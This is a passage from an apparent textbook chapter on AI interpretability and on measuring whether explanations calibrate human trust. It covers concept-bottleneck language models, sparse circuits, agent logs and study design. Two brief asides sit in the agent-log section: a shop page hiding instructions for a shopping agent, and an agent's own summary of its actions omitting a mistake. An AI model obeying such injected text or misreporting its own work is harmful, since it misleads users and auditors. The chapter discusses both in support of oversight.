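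An AI's stated confidence is least informative when people disagree with its answer, which may be when they want that information most. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced quiz players competed in teams with 16 AI agents built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On some questions, a team gave its own answer, saw two agents' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then decided. When asked which element lies midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one agent answered carbon with 93% confidence, and another correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. When people and AI disagreed, following the agents' confidence led to the right answer barely more often than chance.

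Poor calibration contributed to this, but even a well-calibrated score can fail in the same way. Suppose an agent gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 90 are right. The team agrees with 85 of them, of which 83 are right. The agent is then right in only seven of the 15 disagreements. The team tends to disagree with the agent's weakest answers, and the score doesn't take that disagreement into account. When the team disagrees with the agent, it needs evidence about the particular question. Gor and colleagues found that players abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an agent's explanation cited specific clues in the question.

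## Building systems that can be inspected

Citations and confidence scores help people use a system that nobody can inspect. Builders can also make parts of the system readable from the start, as the benefits office did with its rules. How much they can make readable depends on the task, since they can use a short list of rules to decide a claim but not to write a letter.

### Rudin's argument and Lipton's caution

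Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black boxes for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. One of her main examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It draws on more than 130 pieces of information, and its formula is secret. On data from Florida, an algorithm found three rules that were about as accurate. They predict an arrest within two years for:

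- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- anyone with more than three earlier offences.

A judge can apply this list by hand, notice if a defendant's age is wrong and object to the use of sex as a factor. With COMPAS, a typing error can change a defendant's score without anyone noticing.

Rudin argued that, contrary to common belief, interpretable models need not be less accurate than black boxes, at least when the data consists of meaningful facts such as age. Many models usually fit such data about equally well, so she expected at least one of them to be simple. She proposed that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs as well.

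In a 2018 essay, Zachary Lipton warned that "interpretable" has several meanings. It can mean that a person could work through the whole model by hand, that each part makes sense separately, or only that experts understand how the training procedure behaves. A linear model that adds up 10,000 weighted word counts has parts that make sense, but nobody could work through it by hand, and a small neural network might be easier to follow. A supplier who calls a model interpretable should therefore say what a user can do with it.

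Rudin's argument depends on having a readable model that does the job as well as an opaque one. No such model exists for open-ended writing. But many chatbot systems also make decisions, such as whether to refuse a claim, and the argument still applies to those. A team that wants a language model to decide claims should first test how well a short list of rules does on past cases. For generating text, researchers have tried to make parts of the language model readable.

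### Language models with named concepts

A concept bottleneck is a layer that describes the input in terms of named concepts before the model makes its prediction. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) presents one for classifying customer reviews, with concepts such as "overpriced" and "generous portion sizes". The final step adds up the weighted concepts to decide whether a review is positive. Users can switch off a concept they consider unfair or irrelevant. Removing "overpriced" changed the prediction for 2,726 test reviews from negative to positive, and a separate model classified 79% of those reviews as complaining about the price.

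Generation is harder because no list of concepts covers everything a model needs to choose the next word. The researchers therefore added unnamed units alongside the named concepts when they adapted Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model. The model could then choose words using only the unnamed units. To discourage this, the researchers trained a detector to find information about the concepts in the unnamed units, and trained those units to make the detector fail.

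They tested the result by turning up one concept, such as sport, and checking whether the model then wrote about it. The extra training raised the success rate from 52% to 85% for news and from 21% to 76% for encyclopedia topics. On customer reviews, however, the text had a perplexity of 13.0, compared with 6.6 for text from an ordinary version of the model. Perplexity measures how badly another language model predicts the text. Each of these generators had at most 14 named concepts.

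*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger attempt by the company Guide Labs. Its model, Steerling-8B, has eight billion parameters and about 33,700 named concepts. To find the concepts, the company had a language model tag passages from 6.6 million documents by topic, purpose and tone. It grouped the 14 million distinct tags, discarded incoherent groups, had the language model name the rest and merged near-duplicates. A smaller model then labelled 11 billion passages of training text.

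Steerling learned to fill in missing words and to detect the concepts in each passage at the same time. A label shows that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage but not which word expresses it. The training therefore combines the model's estimates $k_t$ for the missing tokens into the probability that the concept occurs at least once:

$$k^{\text{passage}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_t)$$

If the estimates for three tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 0.78. Training pushes this number towards 1 if the passage has the label and towards 0 if it does not.

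When Steerling writes, the score for each possible token $y$ is an exact sum of three parts:

$$\text{score}(y) = n \cdot w_y + u \cdot w_y + r \cdot w_y$$

Here $n$, $u$ and $r$ are lists of numbers. The list $n$ comes from the named concepts, $u$ comes from about 100,000 unnamed concepts that the model developed in training, and $r$ is the residual that neither captures. The list $w_y$ holds the numbers that the final layer uses for token $y$. Each score uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts. The table shows invented contributions to the score for the word "food" in advice about a tablet.

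| Source | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|
| "Medication instructions" | 2.0 |
| "Diet and nutrition" | 1.0 |
| Unnamed concepts | 4.0 |
| Residual | 0.8 |
| Total | 7.8 |

### What leaks around the names

Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 88% of Steerling's predictions, or 89% after they trained it to follow instructions. These figures include unnamed concepts. By the same measure, concepts account for 90% of the score in the invented example (7.0 of 7.8), but named concepts account for only 38%. The published figures therefore don't show how much of an answer comes from named concepts. Trying to name the others after training means returning to post-hoc interpretation.

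A named concept can also encode information that its name doesn't mention. In the researchers' example, a concept called "sports" might also encode gender. The concept's contribution to the score would be correct, but its label would be incomplete. The researchers tried to prevent this by giving the final layer the true labels for part of the training and penalising overlap between named and unnamed concepts. Their measure of that overlap still rose from 1.5 to 2.9 when they trained the model to follow instructions, and a chatbot would use this instruction-trained version.

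The bottleneck is near the end of the network, so it doesn't explain why a concept became active. If Steerling added 36 and 59, a user might see that "arithmetic" contributed to the answer but not how the model did the sum. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim to make the whole model understandable. In Lipton's terms, some parts of the last step can be understood separately, but nobody could work through the model by hand.

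In a small study, eight people rated how well different names fitted the words typical of 34 concepts, on a scale from 1 to 5. The automatically generated names averaged 3.98, names written by people 3.50, and names of related but different concepts 2.72 or less. The ratings show that the generated names suit the text, but the study did not test whether seeing them helps anyone judge an answer.

Users can also strengthen or suppress a concept while Steerling generates text. The researchers scored the results from 0 to 2, combining how clearly the concept appeared with how well the text read. In an early version, strengthening a concept scored 1.02, while asking for it in the prompt scored 1.16. Further training raised the score for strengthening to 1.15. For someone who just wants text about a subject, the concept controls have no clear advantage over a prompt. They are more useful to an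 engineer who wants to check whether a concept affects an answer.

Deleting words from a prompt to explain a model's output creates prompts unlike those the model was trained on. Steerling reduces this problem because it was trained to fill in blanks, so a prompt with a word blanked out is a normal input for it.

### How much performance the concepts cost

Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests, compared with 48.2% for Llama 2 7B and 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B. After instruction training, it averaged 33.6% on a different set of six, compared with 55.4% for Llama 3 8B. The comparison models date from 2023 to 2025, so Steerling is far behind the best models of late 2026. The comparison models also used between two and 16 times as much training computation, so these results cannot show how much of Steerling's shortfall comes from its concepts and how much from less training.

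A better test is the researchers' comparison of small models trained with and without the concept layer. They found that the penalty for adding the layer did not grow with scale over a roughly thousandfold range of computation. The layer made up about 89% of the parameters in a very small model but only 4% in Steerling. This is good evidence that a larger interpretable model is feasible, but nobody has yet built one that competes with the leading chatbots.

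*Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) applies concept layers to proteins and describes earlier work that put them into image generators, including diffusion models. In principle, a user could then adjust a named property of a picture instead of rewording the prompt.

### Sparse models with circuits small enough to trace

The connections in a sparse network are easier to follow. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small models on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. Weights are the parameters that connect units, so setting one to zero removes a connection. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero.

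The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they froze as many units as they could at their average activity while the model still performed well. The units that remained active form the circuit for that task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. When the researchers froze only the circuit and left the rest active, performance collapsed, so the model did depend on the circuit.

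The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. Near the start of the network, one unit detects an opening quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double. Later, an attention head, which copies information between positions in the text, uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text. The model then writes the matching closing mark.

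Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and writes two if the average is high enough. From this, the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with only one bracket. The prediction was correct, and because nobody had seen this failure before, it is much stronger evidence that they understood the circuit than a diagram would be. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same error.

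Each of the three circuits studied by hand took a researcher about a day. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) looked for explanations of single weights and found them for a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models, far more than in ordinary ones. But one weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each, so explaining weights one by one does not explain a whole answer.

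Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues doubt that they will ever reach the level of leading systems. They are research tools and are not available as commercial chatbots. The researchers also trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the models' internal activity. By changing a sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, they made the ordinary model more likely to write the other type. If this works for larger models, engineers could study one important behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests, without making the whole product sparse.

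### Separating the steps around the model

Most companies can't redesign a language model, but they control the software around it. In the retrieval systems that Schneider describes, an orchestration program runs the searches and assembles the model's prompt. Because this is ordinary software, it can record every step exactly, even when the model belongs to another company.

Suppose the chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose. An engineer can use the record to narrow down where the error entered, checking in turn whether the search found the current leaflet, whether the right passage reached the prompt, whether a dosing rule returned the correct number and whether the model changed that number when it wrote the reply. If the prompt was correct and the reply was wrong, the model introduced the error, but the record does not show why.

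Information can bypass these steps, as it can bypass named concepts. If the benefits office gives its chatbot a claimant's whole file, the model may generate its own assessment of the case and mix it into the letter. The office can reduce this risk by giving the model only the rule, the deciding fact and the result. This limits the private facts the model can mention, but the model can still add general claims from its training.

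The record is useful to engineers and auditors, but claimants need a readable version. The record also shows only what the rules did, not whether they are fair.

### Tracing an output to the training data

Some tools search the model's training data as well as the documents retrieved for one answer. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, released OLMoTrace for its OLMo models in 2025. The tool finds long stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training data and keeps those least likely to match by chance. It then fetches documents that contain them, ranks the documents by relevance and highlights the matches. This takes a few seconds, even though the data contains trillions of tokens.

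Anyone can use OLMoTrace with OLMo because the institute has published the training data. Developers of closed models usually keep their data secret, so their users cannot use the tool. OLMoTrace also misses sources that the model paraphrased or translated.

Madsen and colleagues search for similar meaning instead of identical wording, so they can find paraphrases. Steerling converts a passage of its answer into a list of numbers, and a small network translates that list into the format of an index built with another model. The search then returns the closest training passages. The results therefore depend on the translation and on how each model represents similarity.

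Neither kind of match proves that a document caused the answer, meaning that the model would have answered differently if it had not been trained on that document. "Take with food" appears in many documents, and removing any one of them would probably not change the answer. A document can also influence an answer without closely resembling it. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic mathematically estimated the influence of training texts and found that, in larger models, influential texts often shared a theme with the output but few of its words.

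For images, Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues published a method in 2024 that comes closer to testing which training images caused a given output. They adjust a copy of the model until it gets worse at producing a particular generated picture, while trying to preserve its other abilities. They then look for the training images that the altered copy also handles worse, and rank those as the most influential. To check the ranking, they removed the top images from a small training set, trained a new model from scratch and found that it was worse at reproducing the picture.

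An artist who wants to know whether a generator used their work could learn more from this method than from a search for similar-looking images. But the method requires access to the model and its training images, and retraining a large commercial generator to check one picture would be far too expensive.

### Published instructions and system cards

A system prompt consists of standing instructions that a chatbot's software adds to every conversation. It can explain behaviour that would otherwise seem to come from the model itself. In May 2025, Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and began publishing its system prompts.

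Anthropic has published the system prompts for its Claude apps since 2024. They do not cover products that other companies build on Claude with their own instructions, and readers have to trust that the live system uses the published text. Even an accurate prompt shows only what the developer asked for, and the model may not follow it.

A system card describes how a developer tested a system, what risks it found and what it did about them. The practice grew out of model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 so that buyers could see a model's intended uses and how well it works for different groups of people. A hospital can use a card to rule out a product with no relevant tests or to decide what to test itself. The card cannot explain why the system gave a particular answer to a patient, and the developer usually chooses what to include.

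The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led by Stanford researchers, scores developers out of 100 on what they publish. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the areas developers disclosed least about. The researchers changed some criteria between the two years, so part of the fall may reflect a stricter test.

### Activity logs for agents

When an agent browses and buys things for someone, the user needs to know what it did as well as what it wrote. Alan Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers and deployers of agents keep activity logs, alongside identifiers for agents and real-time monitoring. Suppose a user asks an agent for a printer cartridge under €30, and it buys one that does not fit. The log might contain these entries:

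| Time | Entry | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | The user's request, including the printer model | Whether the user gave the right model |
| 10:03 | Copies of three product pages as the agent received them | Whether a page gave false information or contained hidden instructions to the agent |
| 10:05 | The basket and price shown to the user, and the user's approval | Whether the user agreed to this cartridge |
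| 10:06 | The order and payment confirmation | What the agent actually bought |

The log should store copies of the pages because a shop can change them later. The software around the agent should write the log, because an agent's summary of its actions is a self-explanation and may leave out a mistake. A shop or bank may also need proof of what the user approved. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, is designed to provide this with digitally signed records of the user's instructions and the final basket.

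Even a complete log does not show why the agent preferred one cartridge to another. To find out, an engineer could change one page and replay the task. Detailed logs contain addresses, purchases and sometimes passwords, so the operator has to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them. Most users will need a short list of purchases, messages and approvals, with the full record available if something goes wrong.

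### Choosing between built-in transparency and post-hoc methods

The options depend first on how much access a builder has to the model.

| What the builder has | What it can make readable | What still needs a post-hoc method |
|---|---|---|
| A closed model reached through an interface | Retrieval, rules, prompts and logs around the model | Everything inside the model; the builder can only change inputs and compare outputs |
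| An open-weight model | The same, plus a concept layer added by further training | How the rest of the network activates those concepts |
| An open-weight model with public training data | The same, plus a searchable record of what the model learned from | Whether a matching document influenced the answer |
| The means to train a new model | Named concepts from the start, or a small sparse model for research | Whether the names are complete, and most of the computation before the bottleneck |

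Built-in transparency is most clearly worthwhile when a system makes the same kind of decision many times, few facts matter, and mistakes harm people who may need to appeal. Suppose the benefits office tests two systems on 1,000 past claims. A black box gets 920 right, and a set of rules gets 910 right. But caseworkers can check the rules against each file. If this lets them correct at least 11 more mistakes than they would with the black box, the rules lead to more correct final decisions. The office should measure this before choosing the black box.

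A concept model is harder to justify for drafting an email or suggesting names for a shop, because the user can judge the result directly and a less capable model would produce a worse one. For factual questions, a good source may help more than a list of active concepts. A concept model is most worth considering when an organisation can train or host its own model, needs to monitor or control particular subjects, and finds a weaker model good enough for the task.

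Post-hoc methods are the only way to study what a closed model itself does. The builder can test how changing the input changes the answers, but cannot read the model's internal activity or search its training data. The provider may update the model without changing its name, so the builder should record the model version and date for each test and repeat the tests regularly.

If too much uncertainty remains to rely on the model for a decision, the builder can move that decision outside the model. For example, a hospital that rents a closed chatbot can still calculate doses with its own readable rules and block any reply whose dose does not match.

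## How to test whether an explanation calibrates trust

Patients may accept the same wrong answers from a health chatbot even after its builder adds citations, a reasoning trace or a list of active concepts. To test whether an explanation changes this, the builder has to show people right and wrong answers, with and without the explanation, and count how many of each they accept.

Records of ordinary use cannot replace such a test. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) classified what users wrote after 368,644 chatbot answers that contained something to check. In 29% of cases, the user asked for support or disputed the answer. But the transcripts do not show who was right, so researchers cannot tell a user who wrongly disputes a safe dose from one who catches a dangerous dose.

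### Why satisfaction and trust ratings are not enough

Many studies ask users to rate their agreement with a statement such as "I trust this AI", often from 1 to 7. A single rating at the end of a session cannot show whether trust is calibrated. If the average rises from 4 to 5 after a team adds explanations, users may have learned to recognise good answers, or they may believe more of what the AI says whether or not it is correct.

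Trust ratings predict some behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a moderate correlation (0.43, where 1 is a perfect match) between people's trust scores and how often they followed the AI's advice, including bad advice. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users and found that trust correlated with satisfaction (0.50) but not with how often people said they double-checked answers (0.01). The survey measured double-checking with a single question, so it could have missed a weak correlation.

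People can give one explanation higher trust ratings than another yet catch fewer of the AI's errors with it. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) found this when people judged the fat content of meals with an AI's help. People may also follow an AI they consider unreliable. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students rated an assistant that had always been wrong at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% adopted its answer to the last question.

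A team can learn more by asking users how likely each answer is to be correct, as Steyvers and colleagues did, and comparing these estimates with the share of answers that were correct. To find out what users would do with the answers, the team also has to record which ones they accept.

### Counting accepted answers

Two rates describe this behaviour, where *a* is the share of correct answers that users accept and *b* is the share of wrong answers they accept. Overreliance raises *b*, and needless doubt lowers *a*. The difference, *a* − *b*, is the user's discrimination. It is 0 for someone who accepts everything, rejects everything or tosses a coin, and 1 for someone who makes no mistakes.

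The share of all answers that people accept is a poor measure of whether their trust is calibrated. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. They are right every time if the answers they reject are all wrong, but only a third of the time if those answers are all correct.

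For yes-or-no questions, the two rates also determine how often users end up right. If the model is correct with probability *p*, then

$$\text{final accuracy} = pa + (1-p)(1-b)$$

The first term counts correct answers that users accept, and the second counts wrong answers that they reject. Rejecting a wrong answer to an open question does not give the user the right one, so for these questions the formula measures only how accurately users judge the answers.

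Final accuracy can rise without any improvement in discrimination, as these invented figures show.

| What users see | *a* | *b* | *a* − *b* | Final accuracy if the model is right 80% of the time | Final accuracy if it is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 72% | 60% |
| Persuasive explanation | 95% | 75% | 20 points | 81% | 60% |
| Explanation that exposes errors | 80% | 40% | 40 points | 76% | 70% |

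The persuasive explanation looks best with the more accurate model, because accepting more answers, right or wrong, increases appropriate reliance overall when most answers are right. But it doesn't help users find the wrong ones. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a real case in which explanations raised the rate of appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points, with no evidence that people got better at telling correct advice from incorrect. A study should therefore report *a* and *b* separately. A hospital may care mostly about *b*, since accepting a wrong dose can do more harm than checking a right one.

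### Recording the answer before and after advice

If a nurse accepts a wrong dose, she may have believed it already, or the chatbot may have talked her out of the right one. The rate *b* counts both cases alike. To separate them, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, had people answer first, then see the advice, then keep or change their answer. They define two measures. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) shows how often good advice corrects a mistake:

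$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{first answer wrong, advice right, final answer right}}{\text{first answer wrong, advice right}}$$

Relative self-reliance (RSR) shows how often people resist bad advice:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{first answer right, advice wrong, final answer right}}{\text{first answer right, advice wrong}}$$

Suppose a nurse answers 100 yes-or-no questions with a chatbot's advice. In 30 cases she starts out wrong and the chatbot is right, and she switches in 21, so her relative AI reliance (RAIR) is 70%. In 20 cases she starts out right and the chatbot is wrong, and she keeps her answer in 8, so her relative self-reliance (RSR) is 40%. Both measures leave out the other 50 cases, where she and the chatbot agree from the start, because nobody can tell whether she relied on the chatbot or on herself.

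A team needs both figures, since an explanation can improve one while worsening the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR but lowered RSR. The measures can also reveal changes that a questionnaire doesn't. When Schemmer and colleagues highlighted the words that influenced an AI's verdicts on hotel reviews, RAIR rose from 30% to 39%, while average trust stayed at about 4.4 out of 7.

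The two-stage method may make people look more careful than they are, because writing down an answer makes them think before they see the advice, which chatbot users rarely do. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which used the method. A team that wants to predict everyday behaviour should also run a version in which people see the chatbot's answer straight away.

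In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), Guo, Wu and colleagues object that the usual definition of appropriate reliance judges people by information they did not have. Accepting a wrong answer can be reasonable when the evidence for it is good. They therefore compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same evidence. They divide the shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

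In an invented example, a user and a chatbot disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the chatbot is right on 70:

| What the explanation looks like | Cases | Chatbot right | User right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds together | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| Contains a visible flaw | 40 | 16 | 24 |

An ideal reader follows the chatbot only when its explanation holds together, and gets 54 + 24 = 78 answers right. A user who also follows it 60 times, but picks the cases at random, gets about 54 right. This user has no reliance loss, so a warning to trust the chatbot less would not help. The shortfall of 24 comes entirely from failing to notice flaws in the explanations. Even the ideal reader accepts six wrong answers, which the usual definition would count as overreliance.

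### Running the study

The team begins by choosing tasks that participants cannot solve alone but know enough about to follow an explanation. If the tasks are too easy, people ignore the explanation and score highly even when shown only the AI's answer. If the tasks are too hard, participants cannot follow any of the explanations, and *a* and *b* stay close in every group. A pilot without any AI can identify tasks that are too easy. Jones and colleagues gave their 30 two-option questions to 90 other students, who got 47% right. Participants may still look up answers, so the researchers asked about this at the end and excluded those who admitted it. Unusually long pauses and sudden high scores can also suggest that someone looked up answers.

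The test should also use the task that users will face. Asking people to predict what the AI will answer, as in tests of self-explanations, forces them to study the explanation. Buçinca and colleagues found that people preferred one kind of explanation when predicting the AI's answers and another when making their own decisions. The researchers suspect that asking people to think aloud has a similar effect.

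The team next fixes the mix of right and wrong answers. If the model is right 95% of the time and each person sees 20 of its answers, *b* rests on one wrong answer per person. An even split gives the best estimate of both rates, but people who notice many errors may grow suspicious of every answer. Their acceptance would then fall during the session, so the order of the answers should be random. The wrong answers should be the model's own mistakes, because planted ones may be easier to spot, and they should come from questions about as hard as those the model got right. If a few questions account for most of the difference between *a* and *b*, the result may reflect those questions rather than the explanation. The team can put the model's real accuracy into the formula afterwards, though people may behave differently when errors are rare.

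One group must see the answer without the explanation. Otherwise, a final accuracy of 70% might seem to show that the explanation works, even if people would have reached 72% without it. The team should assign people to groups at random and compare how many drop out of each. If a long reasoning trace drives away impatient people, those who remain in that group will be more careful than people in the other groups, and the team can detect this from the group's higher dropout rate.

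Participants need a reason to judge carefully. Schemmer and colleagues paid €5.83 plus 12 cents for each correct decision. With flat pay, some people click through without thinking. Signs of this include very short response times, identical answers to every question and failed attention checks. But a bonus also tempts people to look answers up, and a few cents are a poor substitute for the risk of taking a wrong dose.

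Before analysing any data, the team should preregister the study by publishing its hypotheses, main measure, exclusion rules and planned analysis. Otherwise it can calculate accuracy, *a*, *b*, RAIR, RSR and several trust scores, then base its conclusion on whichever looks best. Readers can suspect this when a paper reports one striking result among many tests, or when its main measure differs from the one in the plan. Jones and colleagues preregistered a prediction that true claims would persuade people more than false ones, and reported that their first experiment did not support it.

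The number of participants depends on the smallest effect worth finding. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

people, where σ² is the variance of the measure from person to person. If each person judges four right and four wrong answers, chance alone gives discrimination a variance of about 0.125. To detect a 15-point difference, each group then needs 16 × 0.125 / 0.15², or about 89 people, and more if people differ in ability. The studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had 309 participants on average, usually spread over several groups.

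A study that is too small produces wide confidence intervals, the ranges of true values that fit the data. Treating each person's repeated judgements as independent can make these intervals too narrow. Khurana and colleagues did this with ratings of spreadsheet chatbots. Results can also depend on who takes part. Of the 22 studies, 20 used novices, and a result from paid online volunteers may not hold for nurses.

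### Arguments for and against an answer

Palod and colleagues followed much of this design. They recruited people online who had finished high school and showed them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges, along with DeepSeek-R1's answers. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

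The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer, another saw the full reasoning trace, and a third saw a summary of the trace. The fourth read a justification by a different model, DeepSeek-V3, which was prompted to explain why the answer was correct. The fifth read that model's arguments for and against the answer. When the answer was right, the argument against it had to rely on possible mistakes, such as a forgotten factor of one half in one integral.

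The paper reports recall, which is *a*, and precision, the share of accepted answers that were correct. Because half the answers were wrong, precision *P* equals *a* / (*a* + *b*), so

$$b = a\,\frac{1-P}{P}$$

For the answer alone, this gives 0.609 × 0.467 / 0.533, or about 53%.

| What participants saw | Precision | Accepted correct answers (*a*) | Accepted wrong answers (*b*) | *a* − *b* | Correct judgements |
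|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 53% | 61% | 53% | 8 points | 54% |
| One-sided justification | 56% | 75% | 58% | 17 points | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 59% | 68% | 47% | 21 points | 60% |
| Reasoning summary | 55% | 65% | 52% | 13 points | 56% |
| Full reasoning trace | 58% | 76% | 55% | 21 points | 60% |

In this sample, the reasoning trace improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones as much as the arguments for and against did. With the trace, *a* was 15 points higher than with the answer alone, and *b* only 2 points higher. The paper also reports *b* directly, in slightly different figures, as 54% in both groups. According to the abstract, however, traces and one-sided justifications are "persuasive but not informative", and only arguments for and against improve this ability. If that were so, the trace would have raised *a* and *b* by similar amounts.

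People who saw the trace accepted more answers, both right and wrong, than people who read arguments for and against. If each group's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers stayed the same with a model that is right 90% of the time, people who saw the trace would judge 73% of its answers correctly, against 66% for people who read both sides. With a model that is right 20% of the time, people who read both sides would do better, judging 56% correctly against 51%. Arguments for and against are therefore the better choice when wrong answers are common or especially harmful.

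The paper's main measure, "false trust", is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. According to its introduction, traces and justifications significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone. But in the reported figures, false trust was lower with every kind of explanation (41% to 44%) than with the answer alone (47%).

Participants' opinions were again a poor guide. They said that 83% of the one-sided justifications helped them understand how the model had reached its answer, although a different model had written those justifications. They said the same of 57% of the traces.

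### What groups of 25 can show

The significance tests do not settle the claim about traces. Palod and colleagues used regressions that allow for differences between people and between problems, but they only compared each condition with the one that gave arguments for and against. The claim depends on comparing the trace with the answer alone, which they did not test.

Two of the study's twelve tests on people's judgements passed the usual threshold of 0.05. People were more likely to accept wrong answers when they saw a one-sided justification than when they saw both sides (p = 0.017), and they judged fewer answers correctly when they saw the answer alone (p = 0.032). The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the conditions had the same effect. A strict correction for twelve tests lowers the threshold to about 0.004, which neither result meets. Overall accuracy did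 not differ significantly between the trace and the two-sided arguments (p = 0.93).

Even the two positive results are fragile. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 58 acceptances out of 100 with the one-sided justification and 45 out of 96 with both sides. A simple comparison of these counts gives a p-value of about 0.12, even if every judgement is treated as independent, and the paper's own effect-size interval for this contrast includes zero. The paper's regression intervals are narrower than independent judgements would give, although allowing for repeated judgements by the same people normally widens them. It is therefore safer to rely on the simple comparison.

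By the sample-size formula, groups of 25 can reliably detect a difference in discrimination of about 28 points, but the largest gap from the answer-only group was about 13. Four of the eight problems were the same for all five groups, and two of those four supplied half of the judgements about wrong answers, so one unusually convincing mistake could shift *b* for a whole group. Some participants did not need an explanation. Those who said they knew the answer to a problem at once made correct judgements 80% of the time when shown only the answer.

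The experiment is good evidence that none of these formats has a very large benefit or harm, at least on problems like these. Showing arguments for and against an answer is worth testing again, because people in this sample who saw them accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. A new study would need more than 150 people in each group to confirm the 8-point gap in *b* between this format and the trace.

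## What experiments found about explanations and trust

Experiments on explanations began before chatbots, and most of the early ones used classifiers. In these experiments, explanations often made people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right. Experiments with language models have mostly had the same result, but in some, people caught more of the AI's mistakes under certain conditions.

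### What studies of classifiers found

In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge whether reviews were positive and answer questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People and the AI together did better than either alone, but explanations added nothing to this gain. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, even when it was wrong.

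One possible reason is that people do not read explanations closely. In the same year, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tried to make 199 people think before accepting advice on reducing the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to give their own answer first, some had to wait for the advice, and some saw it only on request. These designs reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more from the designs.

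Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in 2023 that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they gain from it. They asked people to find the exit of a maze with an AI's help. In a small maze, an explanation made little difference because people could easily solve the maze themselves. In a large one, following a route the AI had drawn was much less work than searching for one, and explanations reduced overreliance. Larger rewards for correct answers also reduced it.

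A chatbot's explanation is usually harder to check than a drawn route. Anyone can see whether the route runs through a wall, but a paragraph about a drug contains further claims that the reader would have to look up.

### Explanations and sources tested together

Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in nine of them. Participants mentioned explanations, sources and contradictions as reasons to believe or doubt an answer. Nine of the 16 also took the explanations, at least in part, as accounts of how ChatGPT had reached its answers, although nothing guaranteed that they were.

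The researchers then ran a preregistered experiment with 308 adults in the United States. Each person answered eight two-option questions with help from a fictional language model called Theta. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation written by ChatGPT, three links from the search service Perplexity, both, or neither. The links were real and mostly accurate. Participants did not learn during the experiment which answers were right.

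| What participants saw | Accepted correct answers (*a*) | Accepted wrong answers (*b*) | *a* − *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

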